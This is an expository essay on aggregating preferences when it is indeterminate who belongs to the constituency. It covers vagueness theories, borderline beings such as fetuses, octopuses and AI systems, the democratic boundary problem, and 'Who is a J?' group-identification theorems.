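# Aggregating preferences when it is indeterminate who counts

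## What it means for membership to be indeterminate

Preference aggregation combines many individuals' preferences into one choice or ranking. Voters do it with ballots, economists do it when they add up people's welfare to compare policies, and AI developers do it when they train a system on the judgements of many people who want different things from it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys this last practice using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. An aggregation rule, such as majority voting, is the procedure that turns the separate preferences into one result. The set of beings whose preferences go into the rule is its constituency.

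Social choice theorists usually take the constituency as given. Barrett and Salles (2004), in *Social Choice with Fuzzy Preferences*, start from a finite set of individuals numbered 1 to n and prove theorems about their preferences. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as a voting rule whose voters are its stakeholders, and stipulates that the company controlling the system is not one of them. Taking the constituency as given is harmless for many purposes, but it causes problems when some beings are neither clearly members nor clearly non-members.

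A clear member belongs to the constituency however one reasonably draws the line. A borderline member is a being whose membership is indeterminate, meaning that even knowing all the facts would not settle whether it belongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a mother who wonders whether her son is obese. She cannot tell by looking, so she calculates his body mass index and then consults a weight-for-height chart. Each test settles some doubts and leaves others. If no possible test could settle the remaining doubts, the boy is an absolute borderline case, and the indeterminacy comes from the concept of obesity itself.

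Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, explain a sharpening as an admissible way of making a vague term precise. "Old" could mean 60 and over, or 65 and over, but not 10 and over, because a ten-year-old is clearly not old. A sharpening of a constituency puts every being either in or out, and keeps all clear members in and all clear outsiders out. Sharpenings must also respect links between borderline cases. If Jim and John are both borderline old and Jim is older, any sharpening that makes John old must make Jim old too. This kind of rule is called a penumbral constraint, after the philosopher Kit Fine's term "penumbral connection".

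Legislatures often choose sharpenings. A voting age of 18, for example, sets an exact cutoff for maturity, but another legislature could choose 17 without getting any fact wrong.

### Where borderline members might turn up

If a constituency is meant to include every being that consciously has preferences, a fetus late in pregnancy is a hard case. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, describes a zygote growing in an artificial incubator until it is a child who can survive alone, and asks whether there is a specific millisecond at which its moral status rises above that of a cat. Consciousness raises the same difficulty. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, reasons that if the fertilized egg is not conscious, the newborn is, and researchers find no abrupt change in between, there is probably a period in which the fetus is neither determinately conscious nor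 determinately not. The timing and length of that period depend on which theory of consciousness is correct, so a fetus at 36 weeks might be a clear member of the constituency on one theory and a borderline member on another.

Membership can also be indeterminate when someone is leaving the constituency, as with a patient near brain death. Schwitzgebel also lists the gradual transitions into and out of consciousness that can accompany anaesthesia and brain injury. Bioethics Today's *The Grey Matters* discusses a proposal by Lizza and colleagues to define death as the permanent loss of the capacity to have interests, a capacity they tie to consciousness. If death in this sense removes someone from the constituency, and the capacity fades gradually, there may be no exact moment of removal.

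Animals with simple preferences raise a different problem. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Birch 2022) describes an experiment by Crook on pygmy octopuses. After an injection of acetic acid the animals groomed the wound, and a local anaesthetic stopped the grooming. They came to prefer the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic and to avoid the one where they had been injured, so they showed a preference, at least in their behaviour. Birch argues that on one popular form of materialism there may be no fact about whether the octopus feels anything. In humans, consciousness goes together with both a function, such as making information available across the whole mind, and the brain mechanism that carries it out. Our use of the word "conscious" doesn't settle which of the two it refers to. An octopus may well have the function, but it almost certainly lacks the mammalian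 mechanism.

Birch contrasts this "radical" indeterminacy with the "mild" kind that arises when a trait evolves or develops by tiny steps. Mild indeterminacy gives many possible lines close together, and Birch expects few living species to fall between them. Radical indeterminacy gives two lines far apart, with birds, fish, insects and octopuses in between.

AI systems could be borderline in either way. A machine might share the function but lack the mechanism, as the octopus may, or it might have only part of the function. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel starts from global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to a wide range of other processes. In the standard version, the human broadcast is all or nothing, but engineers need not build machines that way. A robot might send information about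 walking to one set of subsystems and information about speech to another, with a few connections between them. It could then be indeterminate whether the robot had a workspace.

Many philosophers deny that consciousness could have borderline cases. A review of Michael Tye's book on the subject, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains the intuition by comparing consciousness to a light, which is either on or off, and which is still definitely a light when dim. Schwitzgebel argues by elimination that borderline cases exist. Either nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line somewhere, or some cases are indeterminate. Few people accept either of the first two options. Most scientific theories base consciousness on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns, and give no reason to expect a sharp line at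 any particular degree. He grants that nobody can imagine what borderline consciousness is like, but thinks the demand to do so defeats itself, because imagining what a state is like means imagining a definite experience.

The argument persuades only people who accept a broadly naturalistic picture of the mind, and Schwitzgebel concedes that someone certain that consciousness has a sharp boundary could reject naturalism instead. But even if consciousness does have a sharp boundary, a constituency of morally responsible persons would have borderline members. Dougherty gives the example of Jones, who has some of the capacities that make someone a morally responsible person (rationality, self-governance, the ability to act on ethical reasons) and lacks others.

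A vague criterion can still be useful because it sorts the clear cases. Nobody needs an exact definition of "person" to know that a schoolteacher is one and a teapot is not. Lee Kerckhove and Sara Waller argued that because "person" is vague, it is incoherent and useless in the debate over abortion. McBrayer rejects this conclusion in *Foetal Personhood, Vagueness and Abortion*.

### Ignorance, disagreement and vague preferences

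Uncertainty about whether a being belongs often comes from ignorance rather than indeterminacy. Before detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints, they could not tell which of two twins had committed a murder, but there was still a fact about which one did it. Much research on AI consciousness assumes that there is likewise a fact about whether a machine is conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) estimates the probability that a system is conscious, and found that the evidence weighed against consciousness in the language models of 2024. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) also treats the problem as uncertainty about whether a system is conscious. Such a probability makes sense if the system either is conscious or is not. If there is no fact about this, further evidence can refine the description of the machine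 without ever settling whether it belongs.

The two diagnoses can fit the same evidence. The philosopher Ned Block holds that consciousness is either the function or the brain mechanism, but that nobody can know which, while David Papineau holds that neither is determinately the right answer. An experiment on an octopus would not settle their disagreement, because they agree about the octopus and differ over what the word "conscious" refers to.

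People may also disagree about the criterion itself, so two people who each apply an exact test can still reach different answers. *Artificial Persons* (2026) collects a range of views on what could give an AI system moral standing, including consciousness, agency, sufficiently complex preferences and goals, and relationships with others. The criterion for death has also become contested. Singer and Camosy (2023), writing in Project Syndicate, trace how the consensus on brain death broke down, partly through the case of Jahi McMath, whose family refused to accept that a girl with a beating heart and a warm body was dead. But a case can be borderline without anyone disagreeing about it. Dougherty gives the example of Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in string. Most people would soon agree that he is a borderline case of a kitten.

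Disagreement over the criterion for membership can still turn into indeterminacy if no argument could ever show that one of the rival criteria was correct, and each fitted the purpose of the constituency equally well. It would then be reasonable to treat each criterion as a sharpening. Whether these conditions hold is an ethical question. Disagreement alone does not show that they do, since one side may be wrong.

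Finally, a being may clearly belong to the constituency but have vague preferences. Barrett and Salles imagine a listener with two recordings of Beethoven's *Grosse Fuge*, who to some extent prefers the Berg Quartet's for its energy and to some extent the Juilliard Quartet's for its poetry. Piggins and Salles describe a university department choosing between a better researcher and a better teacher, where a member may find no clear order between the two. The listener clearly belongs to any constituency that includes music lovers, and the department member to any that includes staff. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about experience when he says that someone can determinately picture a speckled hen without picturing any determinate number of speckles.

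The literature on fuzzy social choice deals mostly with vague preferences. Its basic device comes from fuzzy set theory, in which membership in a set is a matter of degree, from 0 to 1. In most of this work, the members of the set are pairs of options. For each pair, a function p(x, y) gives the degree to which a person prefers x to y, and both p(x, y) and p(y, x) can be above zero. The listener might have p(x, y) = 0.6 and p(y, x) = 0.3. In *Fuzzy Social Choice Theory*, Gibilisco, Gowen and colleagues (2014) ask how the classic theorems change when fuzzy preferences replace strict ones.

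Allowing preferences to be fuzzy, or to hold to a degree, changes less than one might hope. Arrow's theorem, the founding result of the field, shows that with three or more options, no rule for ranking them can meet a few modest conditions unless one person dictates the outcome. Barrett and Salles present a fuzzy counterpart. Under fuzzy versions of Arrow's conditions, and if society must have some degree of preference between any two options, there is one individual such that whenever that person prefers x to y to some degree and y to x to none, society does too. Both results assume n people whose membership nobody questions. Barrett and Salles note that their analysis fits voting poorly, because a ballot paper is not vague even if the voter's feelings were mixed. With a borderline member, the problem arises before the vote, when somebody has to decide whether to give that person a ballot.

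*Fuzzy Group Identification Problems* (Fioravanti and Tohmé 2019) is an exception, because it gives degrees to group membership. It builds on a question that Asa Kasher and Ariel Rubinstein posed in 1997, "Who is a J?", in which each person in a society has an opinion about which of its people belong to some group J. In the fuzzy version, each opinion is a degree, and the task is to combine the opinions. The paper shows that using degrees avoids some of the impossibility results that Kasher and Rubinstein proved. But the people who hold the opinions form a finite society given in advance, so the model assumes that it is already settled whose opinions count, which is the question at issue here.

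### Three accounts of a borderline member

Epistemicists hold that every vague word has an exact boundary and that vagueness is ignorance of where it lies. A borderline member is therefore either in the constituency or out of it, but nobody can find out which. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, thinks the boundary depends on how many different speakers use the word, which makes its location extremely hard to predict. An epistemicist can still assign probabilities to different locations for the boundary, much as one would with ordinary ignorance. One objection is that whether someone counts in a vote could then depend on how people habitually use a word. Dougherty asks whether a moral quandary should end because an anthropologist reports on how a community uses the word "wrong", and the same doubt applies to "person" or "member".

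Supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden boundary. They count a statement as true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither if the sharpenings differ. So "this fetus is a member" may be neither true nor false, while "this fetus is either a member or not a member" is true because it holds wherever the line falls. The approach respects penumbral constraints automatically. Critics object that if borderline beings stand in an order, every sharpening has a last being admitted, so "there is a last being admitted" is true even though it is not true of any particular being that it is the last. On this theory, an aggregation rule has to work with a set of possible constituencies that have no probabilities attached.

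Degree theorists assign each borderline being a number between 0 and 1. A being might be a member to degree 0.4, which naturally suggests counting its vote at less than full weight. One objection is that it is hard to see what would make 0.4 right and 0.41 wrong. Barrett and Salles mention using ordered labels such as "a little" and "very much" instead, but a vote can't be multiplied by a label. Another objection is that the usual rule for "and" makes some contradictions partly true. Under that rule, a statement joined by "and" is only as true as its least true part, so if a being is a member to degree 0.5, "it is a member and it is not a member" is half true, whereas supervaluationists can call it plainly false.

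### A vote with ten borderline members

Who counts as a member can decide the outcome of a vote. In a vote between two options, 52 of 100 clear members prefer A and 48 prefer B, while ten borderline members all prefer B. If the organisers leave out the borderline members, A wins by 52 to 48. If they include them all, B wins by 58 to 52, even though nobody has changed their mind and every vote still counts equally.

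Suppose a penumbral constraint puts the ten in a fixed order, as gestational age might order fetuses, so that anyone who admits one of them must also admit all those further along. The only remaining choice is how many to admit, from none to all ten, so there are 11 sharpenings.

| Borderline members admitted | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result | Number of sharpenings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 52 | 48 to 51 | A wins | 4 |
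| 4 | 52 | 52 | Tie | 1 |
| 5 to 10 | 52 | 53 to 58 | B wins | 6 |

An epistemicist would say that one of the 11 lines is the real one, and that the vote has a correct result which nobody can know. For a supervaluationist, "A wins" and "B wins" are both neither true nor false. The share of sharpenings that favour B does not measure how likely B is to be the rightful winner, because it changes with the constraint even when the votes stay the same. B wins on six of the 11 lines and A on four. With no constraint, the organisers could admit any of the 1,024 subsets of the ten, and A wins with 176 of these, ties with 210 and loses with 638. If the indeterminacy is of Birch's radical kind and affects all ten alike, the only sharpenings are to admit everyone or no one, and each option wins under one of them.

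The example also simplifies by supposing that exactly ten beings are borderline. "Borderline" is itself a vague word, like "twilight", which has no start that people can pinpoint. There might be an eleventh being that is neither clearly borderline nor clearly not borderline.

Often this indeterminacy doesn't affect the outcome. If the 100 clear members had split 60 to 40 for A, the ten borderline members could have raised B's total to at most 50. A would win on every sharpening, whether there are 11 or 1,024, so its victory would be robust.

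## Why a vote cannot settle who votes

A preliminary vote on whether to admit the ten borderline members would not settle their status, because the organisers would first have to decide whether the ten could take part in it. That decision raises the same dispute, and it also determines whether A or B wins if everyone votes with the final result in mind. If only the 100 clear members take part, the 52 supporters of A keep the ten out and A wins. If the ten take part too, the motion to admit them passes by 58 to 52, and B wins.

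The same problem can arise even when people vote honestly on membership, without thinking about A and B. Suppose 54 of the clear members believe the ten do not belong, while the other 46 and the ten themselves believe they do. The ten are kept out by 54 to 46 if only the clear members vote, but get in by 56 to 54 if all 110 people vote.

### The regress

Political theorists call the question of which people should make up the group that decides democratically the boundary problem. The best-known argument that no vote can solve it comes from a 1983 article by the political theorist Frederick Whelan, which Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, quotes at length before rejecting it. The argument runs as follows:

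1. A decision is democratic only if the right people make it.
2. Before they can make it, somebody must decide who the right people are.
3. That earlier decision must be democratic too, so the right people must make it.
4. Somebody must therefore decide, earlier still, who the right people for that decision are, and so on without end.

Whelan called this "a regression from which no procedural escape is possible". He argued that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it cannot create the group it presupposes. He hoped that admitting this would moderate the claims people make for democracy as the only foundation of legitimate government. Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, complained in 1970 that the great political philosophers had almost totally neglected the problem. In 1989 he concluded that nobody could solve it "from within democratic theory".

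If Whelan and Dahl are right, the problem also affects decisions made by an electorate that nobody currently disputes. In the opening paper of *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (ed. Bowman, 2022), Robert Goodin quotes Whelan's worry that even faultless voting within a community depends on the "inescapably undemocratic decisions" that defined the community.

Whelan discussed the example of Northern Ireland, and Arrhenius updates it with the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland each held a referendum on the agreement, while the people of Great Britain had only their government to represent them. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have considered both electorates products of an arbitrary border. The choice of electorate mattered, since an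 estimated 96% of Catholics in Northern Ireland supported the agreement but only 52% of Protestants did. The Unionist and the nationalist could both be committed democrats who wanted a referendum to decide. But a referendum on which referendum to hold would also have needed an electorate, and they would have disagreed about it for the same reasons.

One way to stop the regress is to accept whatever electorate a society already has. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that outsiders might disapprove of a society that denied people the vote because of their race, religion or sex, but should not call it undemocratic, because every people must define itself. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song 2012) sets out Dahl's objection. On Schumpeter's view, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty could vote, and excluding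 Black people did not make the American South less democratic. Schumpeter also assumed that a people already existed to define itself.

Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, suggested that the regress could end with a vote that includes everybody. He later withdrew the suggestion, because nothing guarantees that each step back brings in more people than the one before. "Everybody" is also vague, because some members are borderline. The organisers of such a vote would have to decide whether "everybody" included a fetus at 36 weeks or an octopus.

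### Democracy as an ideal and as a method

Arrhenius thinks that the regress is persuasive because people confuse two meanings of "democracy". It can mean a normative ideal, which is a view about what ultimately makes an institution good or just, or a decision method, which is a practical procedure for getting closer to the ideal. He illustrates the difference with utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise well-being. Someone who tried to calculate the effects of every action would often get them wrong, and might do better by following rules of thumb such as keeping promises. This makes utilitarianism a poor decision method, but it could still be the correct ideal.

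Arrhenius argues that if democracy is a decision method, we shouldn't expect it to determine its own voters. Who should vote depends on the ideal that justifies the method and on the relevant facts. A utilitarian would assign voting rights to produce the most well-being, while a follower of John Rawls would consider basic liberties and the position of the worst-off.

If democracy is an ideal, it needs its own criterion of membership. Arrhenius favours the all-affected interests principle, on which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Applying this principle requires a theory of which effects matter and an analysis of how the decision would affect people. Arguments and evidence can supply both without a vote. Similarly, Arrhenius points out, no utilitarian has ever proposed using the utilitarian principle to determine what well-being is.

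Arrhenius rejects the premise that an earlier democratic decision must determine who is entitled to vote. Whelan might insist that a principle of membership is legitimate only if people adopt it democratically. Arrhenius replies that nobody could then ever have been justified in introducing democracy to an undemocratic country.

This reply succeeds against the regress as Whelan stated it. If there is a correct answer about who belongs, a group can be the right group even though no vote confirmed it. People will still disagree about the answer, and Arrhenius considers holding a single vote on what should count as being affected. He thinks everyone should take part in that vote but admits that this is impossible in practice.

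The reply is less successful when the criterion is vague. Arrhenius mentions borderline cases only in passing, in a comparison with tallness. He thinks that people's inability to measure height exactly doesn't make a definition of tallness any worse, and that some procedures are clearly better than others despite the borderline cases. He is right about the procedures, because one that excludes half of the clear members is worse than one that excludes none, however vague the boundary is. But inexact measurement isn't what makes someone borderline tall, since a man who knows he is exactly 178 centimetres tall could still be a borderline case.

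Arrhenius calls the choice between theories of membership "an epistemic question", which assumes that there is something to find out. Epistemicists can agree, since they believe in a hidden boundary, but if nobody can discover it, it is no help in drawing up an electoral roll. For supervaluationists, the ideal rules out some electorates but provides no way to choose between the rest. In the example with ten borderline members in a fixed order, all 11 sharpenings would remain. Somebody would have to pick one, and if they picked it by voting, the regress would start again, though it would be smaller because it would concern only the ten borderline members.

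Letting only the clear members decide who else votes would stop the regress, but existing voters have a reason to turn newcomers away, because each new vote dilutes their own. Goodin gives an example from Britain. Before the Reform Act of 1832, the *Poor Man's Guardian* predicted that people who had just won the vote would help others to win it, but the newly enfranchised middle class was in no hurry to do so. The organisers would also need to know exactly who the clear members were, and "clear member" is vague too.

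Arrhenius describes one regress of votes that turns out to be harmless. Three people with equal stakes choose between two options. How the first person votes affects the other two, so the all-affected interests principle seems to entitle them to a vote on how the first person should vote, and then to a vote on that vote. But the same people have the same stakes at every level, so the extra votes only repeat the original choice, with the same distribution of influence. This defence works because the list of three people never changes. In the vote with ten borderline members, people are unsure who belongs on the list, and every extra vote repeats that uncertainty.

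### What the vote is for

Song argues that Whelan's circle is vicious only if democracy is just a procedure. She recommends first asking why anyone should want democracy, then using the answer to work out who belongs. Her own answer is political equality, which requires members to have equal rights and equal opportunities to influence decisions. Solidarity among members helps bring about this equality. She concludes that the borders of the territorial state should also be the borders of the electorate, because states protect equal rights, are the main place where solidarity develops, and give representatives a clear set of constituents.

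Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, appeals to the same two values but thinks that besides choosing the members, people have to settle where the group's decisions apply and which issues it may decide. Oxford City Council, for example, decides about rubbish collection in Oxford but not about health services. When a group's decisions badly affect outsiders, the remedy might be to admit them or to take the issue away from the group. Miller adds that admitting people doesn't always help them, because a new minority may lose every vote, or its arrival may make the majority more hostile to it. He favours groups with a stable membership that decide many issues over time, since someone who loses one vote can then expect to win others.

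Laura Valentini argues in *Who Should Decide?* (2024) that democracy is one answer to the question of who should decide, and the right one only where it serves values such as equality, peace and security. A donor should choose which charity receives his money because the money is his. A teacher should set the exam for her own course because that tends to produce good exams. Valentini doubts that any general principle covers all such cases.

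She tests this on her own experience as an Italian citizen living in Britain in 2016, when she could not vote in the Brexit referendum or the American presidential election. She thought the American result would probably affect her more, yet her exclusion from the referendum troubled her more. Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas the United States could not have given a vote to everyone its election affected. She had also moved to Britain on the understanding that she would have the rights of an EU citizen there, and the referendum could change those terms without her having a vote.

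The purpose of a vote can settle some borderline cases that a criterion alone leaves open. If an electoral roll has to be stable and easy to check, that is a reason to draw the line at a birthday rather than at an equally admissible point that nobody could identify. But purposes can conflict. Protecting vulnerable beings favours a wide constituency, while having voters who understand the issues favours a narrow one. There may be no fact about exactly how to weigh these aims, in which case several sharpenings would remain.

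Miller also distinguishes between having a say in a decision and having one's interests considered. Job applicants have a great deal at stake in a hiring decision, and the committee should consider each of them fairly, but they have no right to sit on it. Voters could likewise consider the interests of a fetus or an octopus without giving it a ballot. The distinction is less useful for a welfare sum, where considering a being's preferences means adding them to the total. Deciding whose preferences to consider is then the same as choosing the constituency.

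### Letting people label one another

The fuzzy version described earlier extends the model of group identification that Kasher and Rubinstein set out in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* in 1997. In the original model, each person labels everyone in a fixed society, including themselves, as in or out, and a rule combines the labels into a single group. Israel, for example, has to answer such a question when it determines who counts as a Jew under its Law of Return.

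Suppose the society consists of a, b and c. Person a labels a and b as in, b labels all three as in, and c labels only a as in. The simplest rule, self-labelling, admits everyone who labels themselves as in, so the group contains a and b.

Kasher earlier proposed a different method, which starts with the people whom everyone accepts, adds anyone whom a member accepts, and repeats until there is nobody left to add. In the example, everyone accepts a, a accepts b, and b accepts c, so the group contains all three people, even though c thinks she doesn't belong. The table compares these rules with two others and shows what happens if a stops accepting b.

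| Rule | Members under the original labels | Members if a stops accepting b |
|---|---|---|
| Admit whoever labels themselves as in | a, b | a, b |
| Admit whoever a majority labels as in | a, b | a |
| Start with those whom everyone accepts, then add anyone a member accepts | a, b, c | a |
| Start with those who label themselves as in, then add anyone a member accepts | a, b, c | a, b, c |

Kasher wanted a fair method that would treat all opinions equally at the start. But Kasher and Rubinstein acknowledge that starting with those everyone accepts, instead of, say, those who accept themselves, is hard to justify. After a's change of mind, the first starting point admits one person and the second admits three.

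Kasher and Rubinstein proved that self-labelling is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- Consensus: someone whom everyone labels as in is in, and someone whom everyone labels as out is out.
- Symmetry: if two people occupy mirror-image positions in the pattern of labels, either both are in or both are out.
- Monotonicity: a member who gains a supporter stays in, and a non-member who loses one stays out.
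- Independence: whether someone is in depends only on the labels that this person receives and on which other people are in.
- The liberal principle: if anyone labels themselves as in, the group is not empty, and if anyone labels themselves as out, the group is not the whole society.

To prove this, suppose a rule meets all five conditions but leaves out Iris, who labels herself as in. By monotonicity, she remains out if everyone else labels her as out. Call the resulting group M. Now suppose instead that Iris and the members of M each label only themselves as in, and everyone else labels nobody as in. By consensus, only Iris and the members of M can be in the group. By symmetry, either all of them are in or none are, and by the liberal principle the group can't be empty, so Iris is in. But she receives the same labels as before, and the other members are still those of M, so by independence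 she should still be out. A similar argument covers people who label themselves as out.

Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"*, later showed that three of the five conditions are enough. Alan Miller, in *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification*, derives self-labelling differently. He requires, among other things, that a rule give the same result whether people judge two criteria together or separately. Majority voting fails this test. Suppose one of three people thinks a being is both conscious and rational, another thinks it is only conscious, and the third thinks it is only rational. A majority finds it conscious and a majority finds it rational, but only one person thinks it is both.

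Whether the liberal principle is reasonable depends on the group. Kasher's method violates it, and he did not think fairness alone required it. Kasher and Rubinstein suggest that fairness may require some self-determination in a political group but not in a profession. Calling oneself a surgeon, for instance, should not be enough to make one a surgeon.

Another of their theorems resembles Arrow's. It assumes everyone agrees that the group includes at least one person but not the whole society, and it requires the result to respect this. It also strengthens independence, so that whether someone is in the group depends only on the labels that person receives. The only rules that satisfy both consensus and this stronger independence are dictatorships, in which the labels one fixed person assigns decide who is in the group. Saporiti (2011) gives a direct proof in *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility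 Theorem*.

Majority voting fails here because it can admit everyone even when all the voters agree that somebody is an outsider. If a accepts a and b, b accepts a and c, and c accepts b and c, then each person has two supporters out of three and is admitted, although each voter rejects someone. Self-labelling also fails, because it admits everyone if each person accepts only themselves.

A third theorem concerns societies that sort themselves into any number of groups. Suppose a rule puts two people together whenever everyone in the society does, and depends only on opinions about whether those two belong together. Kasher and Rubinstein show that such a rule must be an oligarchy, in which two people share a group exactly when every member of some fixed set of people says they do. They warn against reading these theorems as recommendations. Their theorems do not show that people should always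 define themselves, just as Arrow's theorem does not support dictatorship. Someone who dislikes a result can use the theorem to find the condition they reject.

### Balancing self-labelling against the majority

*Between Liberalism and Democracy* (Samet and Schmeidler 1998, published 2003) studies rules that lie between self-labelling and majority voting. The published version calls them consent rules. Each rule has a threshold s, from 1 to n/2 + 1 in a society of n people. A person keeps the label they give themselves if at least s people, including them, agree with it. Otherwise they get the opposite label.

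In a society of five, Dora labels herself as in and one other person agrees. If s is 1, the rule is self-labelling and she is in. If s is 2, she has just enough support and is in. If s is 3, the rule is majority voting and she is out. These rules are equivalent to weighted majority votes on Dora's membership, in which the other four have one vote each and Dora has five, three or one respectively. The rules can also admit people against their will. When s is 2, a person who labels herself as out is still in if all four others label her as in.

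Samet and Schmeidler prove that the consent rules are the only ones that meet four conditions. A rule must be monotonic, and whether someone is in must depend only on the labels that person receives. The rule must also give the same result whether people name the insiders or the outsiders, which Samet and Schmeidler call duality. The result must not change if people swap names. These conditions don't determine s, so somebody has to choose it before the labelling starts. A vote on s would need voters and a rule of its own.

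Samet and Schmeidler also ask whether a group can define itself without circularity. If only Hobbits may decide who is a Hobbit, it seems that we must identify the Hobbits before they can decide. Samet and Schmeidler avoid this problem by letting everyone label everyone and then testing the result. The group should stay the same if outsiders change their opinions about the insiders. Majority voting fails this test. In the table's last column, it leaves a as the only member, but if b and c then labelled a as out, a would lose her place. An alternative test applies the same rule twice, once to find the Hobbits and once to find the people who define Hobbits, and requires the two groups to match. A monotonic rule that satisfies independence and duality can pass either test only if it is self-labelling.

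So a group can define itself without circularity if each person decides their own membership, but then it cannot refuse anyone who claims to belong. The model also still assumes a fixed society of people whose labels count. Suppose a, b and c keep their original labels, but it is indeterminate whether a fourth being, d, belongs to this society. If d is in the society, it accepts only itself, and nobody else accepts it. Under self-labelling, including d changes the result from a and b to a, b and d. Kasher's method admits all three people without d, but it admits nobody if d is included, because no one is then accepted by everyone.

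### Labels that come in degrees

In *The problem of collective identity in a fuzzy environment*, Alcantud and de Andrés Calle let both the labels and the results take any value from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, six people label themselves and one another. The fourth person receives the labels 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, and the second 0.4 is his own. His degree of membership is 0.4 by self-labelling, 0.3 if the rule takes the lowest label, 0.6 if it takes the highest, and 0.45 if it takes the average.

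Averaging avoids the theorem about dictatorships. It respects unanimous opinions and judges each person separately, but has no dictator. In the example where each of three people has two supporters, everyone belongs to degree two-thirds. But if the organisers need a list of people who will each receive one ballot, they must convert these degrees into a yes or a no. If they admit everyone above one half, they admit all three people, and the original problem returns. Alcantud and de Andrés Calle's majoritarian rule has a similar cutoff. It gives full membership to anyone whose average is above one half and leaves everyone else at their average. In the six-person example, the fifth person's average of 0.6 becomes 1, while the fourth person stays at 0.45.

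Their more flexible rules give a weight to every possible set of labellers, which helps when some opinions are redundant. In another example, the first two of three labellers have a weight of 0.45 each but only 0.5 together, perhaps because they rely on the same information. The first labeller gives someone a label of 0.18, the second gives 0.16 and the third gives 0.10. All three grant at least 0.10, which counts in full. The first two both grant a further 0.06, which counts at their joint weight of 0.5, and the first alone grants another 0.02, which counts at 0.45. The result is 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.009 = 0.139. These rules can represent expertise and overlap quite precisely, but somebody must first decide how much weight to give each person's opinion.

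### Beings that cannot label anyone

All of these rules need a label from every being in the society. A fetus or an octopus can't label anyone, so the organisers have to decide how to treat its blank ballot. If they count each blank as "out", self-labelling excludes that being, and Kasher's method excludes everyone, because one blank ballot prevents anybody from having unanimous support.

The organisers could instead ask people to name the outsiders. The being again names nobody, so self-labelling now admits it, because it has not named itself as an outsider. Duality prevents the wording from affecting the result only when everyone answers the question.

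Other consent rules can also depend on the blank. Suppose the society is four adults and a fetus, three of the adults accept the fetus, and s is 2. If the blank counts as "out", the fetus and the fourth adult both label the fetus "out", and two such labels are enough to exclude it. If the blank counts as "in", the fetus is admitted. A majority vote would admit it either way. But if only two of the four adults accepted it, a majority vote would also depend on the blank.

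A proxy could fill in the ballot. Arrhenius mentions proxies for children, future generations and animals, and in a paper in Bowman's collection he imagines "guardian angels" who vote in the interests of future people. But a proxy who acts for a fetus will presumably label the fetus a member. Under self-labelling, whoever decides which beings get proxies would then decide which beings are members.

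Samet and Schmeidler also describe a version of their model in which one set of people judges a separate set. Nobody judges themselves, so those being judged don't need to be able to answer. The 100 clear members could then judge the ten borderline ones. But the judges have to be chosen before the model is applied, and putting the ten among those to be judged already denies them a vote on whether they are admitted.

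## The all-affected interests principle and its vague edge

Every rule for letting people label one another starts from a society that somebody has already chosen. A principle of membership could determine who belongs to that society. Democratic theorists most often discuss the all-affected interests principle, which gives a say in a decision to everyone whose interests it affects. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Emperor Justinian's law code that what touches everyone similarly needs everyone's approval. Many scholars credit Dahl with its modern use. In 1970 he called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion, but he was uneasy about its implications. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should take part in US elections because the results affected them so much.

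Later versions differ in whom they include and how much power they give each person. Dahl's gives people a right to participate in any government whose decisions affect them. Arrhenius also collects Lars Bergström's version, which gives every affected individual a vote, and Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's, which makes power proportional to what each person has at stake. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, use "if and only if", which also excludes people whose interests the decision does not affect. Lagerspetz's fuller version, in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015), gives competent adults an equal right to take part if and only if the decision is likely to affect their interests significantly.

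Arrhenius supports the principle, but he admits that many people agree with it partly because its wording is so imprecise. He describes it as open to many interpretations and "precisifications" (sharpenings). So two people can endorse the principle while having different constituencies in mind.

### Interests, amounts and possibilities

A decision can affect a being's interests only if the being has interests. Arrhenius wants a measure of what an individual has at stake, and thinks philosophers could develop it as they develop theories of welfare. But those theories differ on whether simple animals have interests. If having interests means having preferences that show in behaviour, the octopus that avoided one chamber has them. If it means being able to feel better or worse, there may be no fact, on Birch's view, about whether the octopus has any.

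Most writers in this debate avoid the problem by stipulation. Lagerspetz writes "competent adults" to set aside controversies about children, animals, future generations and natural objects. Arrhenius also restricts his main question to people who are politically competent and able to take part. This restriction is legitimate, but it excludes most of the beings whose membership is likely to be indeterminate.

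The principle is also vague about how large an effect has to be. Arrhenius discusses Barsebäck, a Swedish nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen. The Danes had hardly any influence over where Sweden built it, although all of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres. People in Copenhagen clearly had a significant stake in the decision, and people in New Zealand clearly did not. The danger fell gradually with distance and did not stop being significant at any particular metre.

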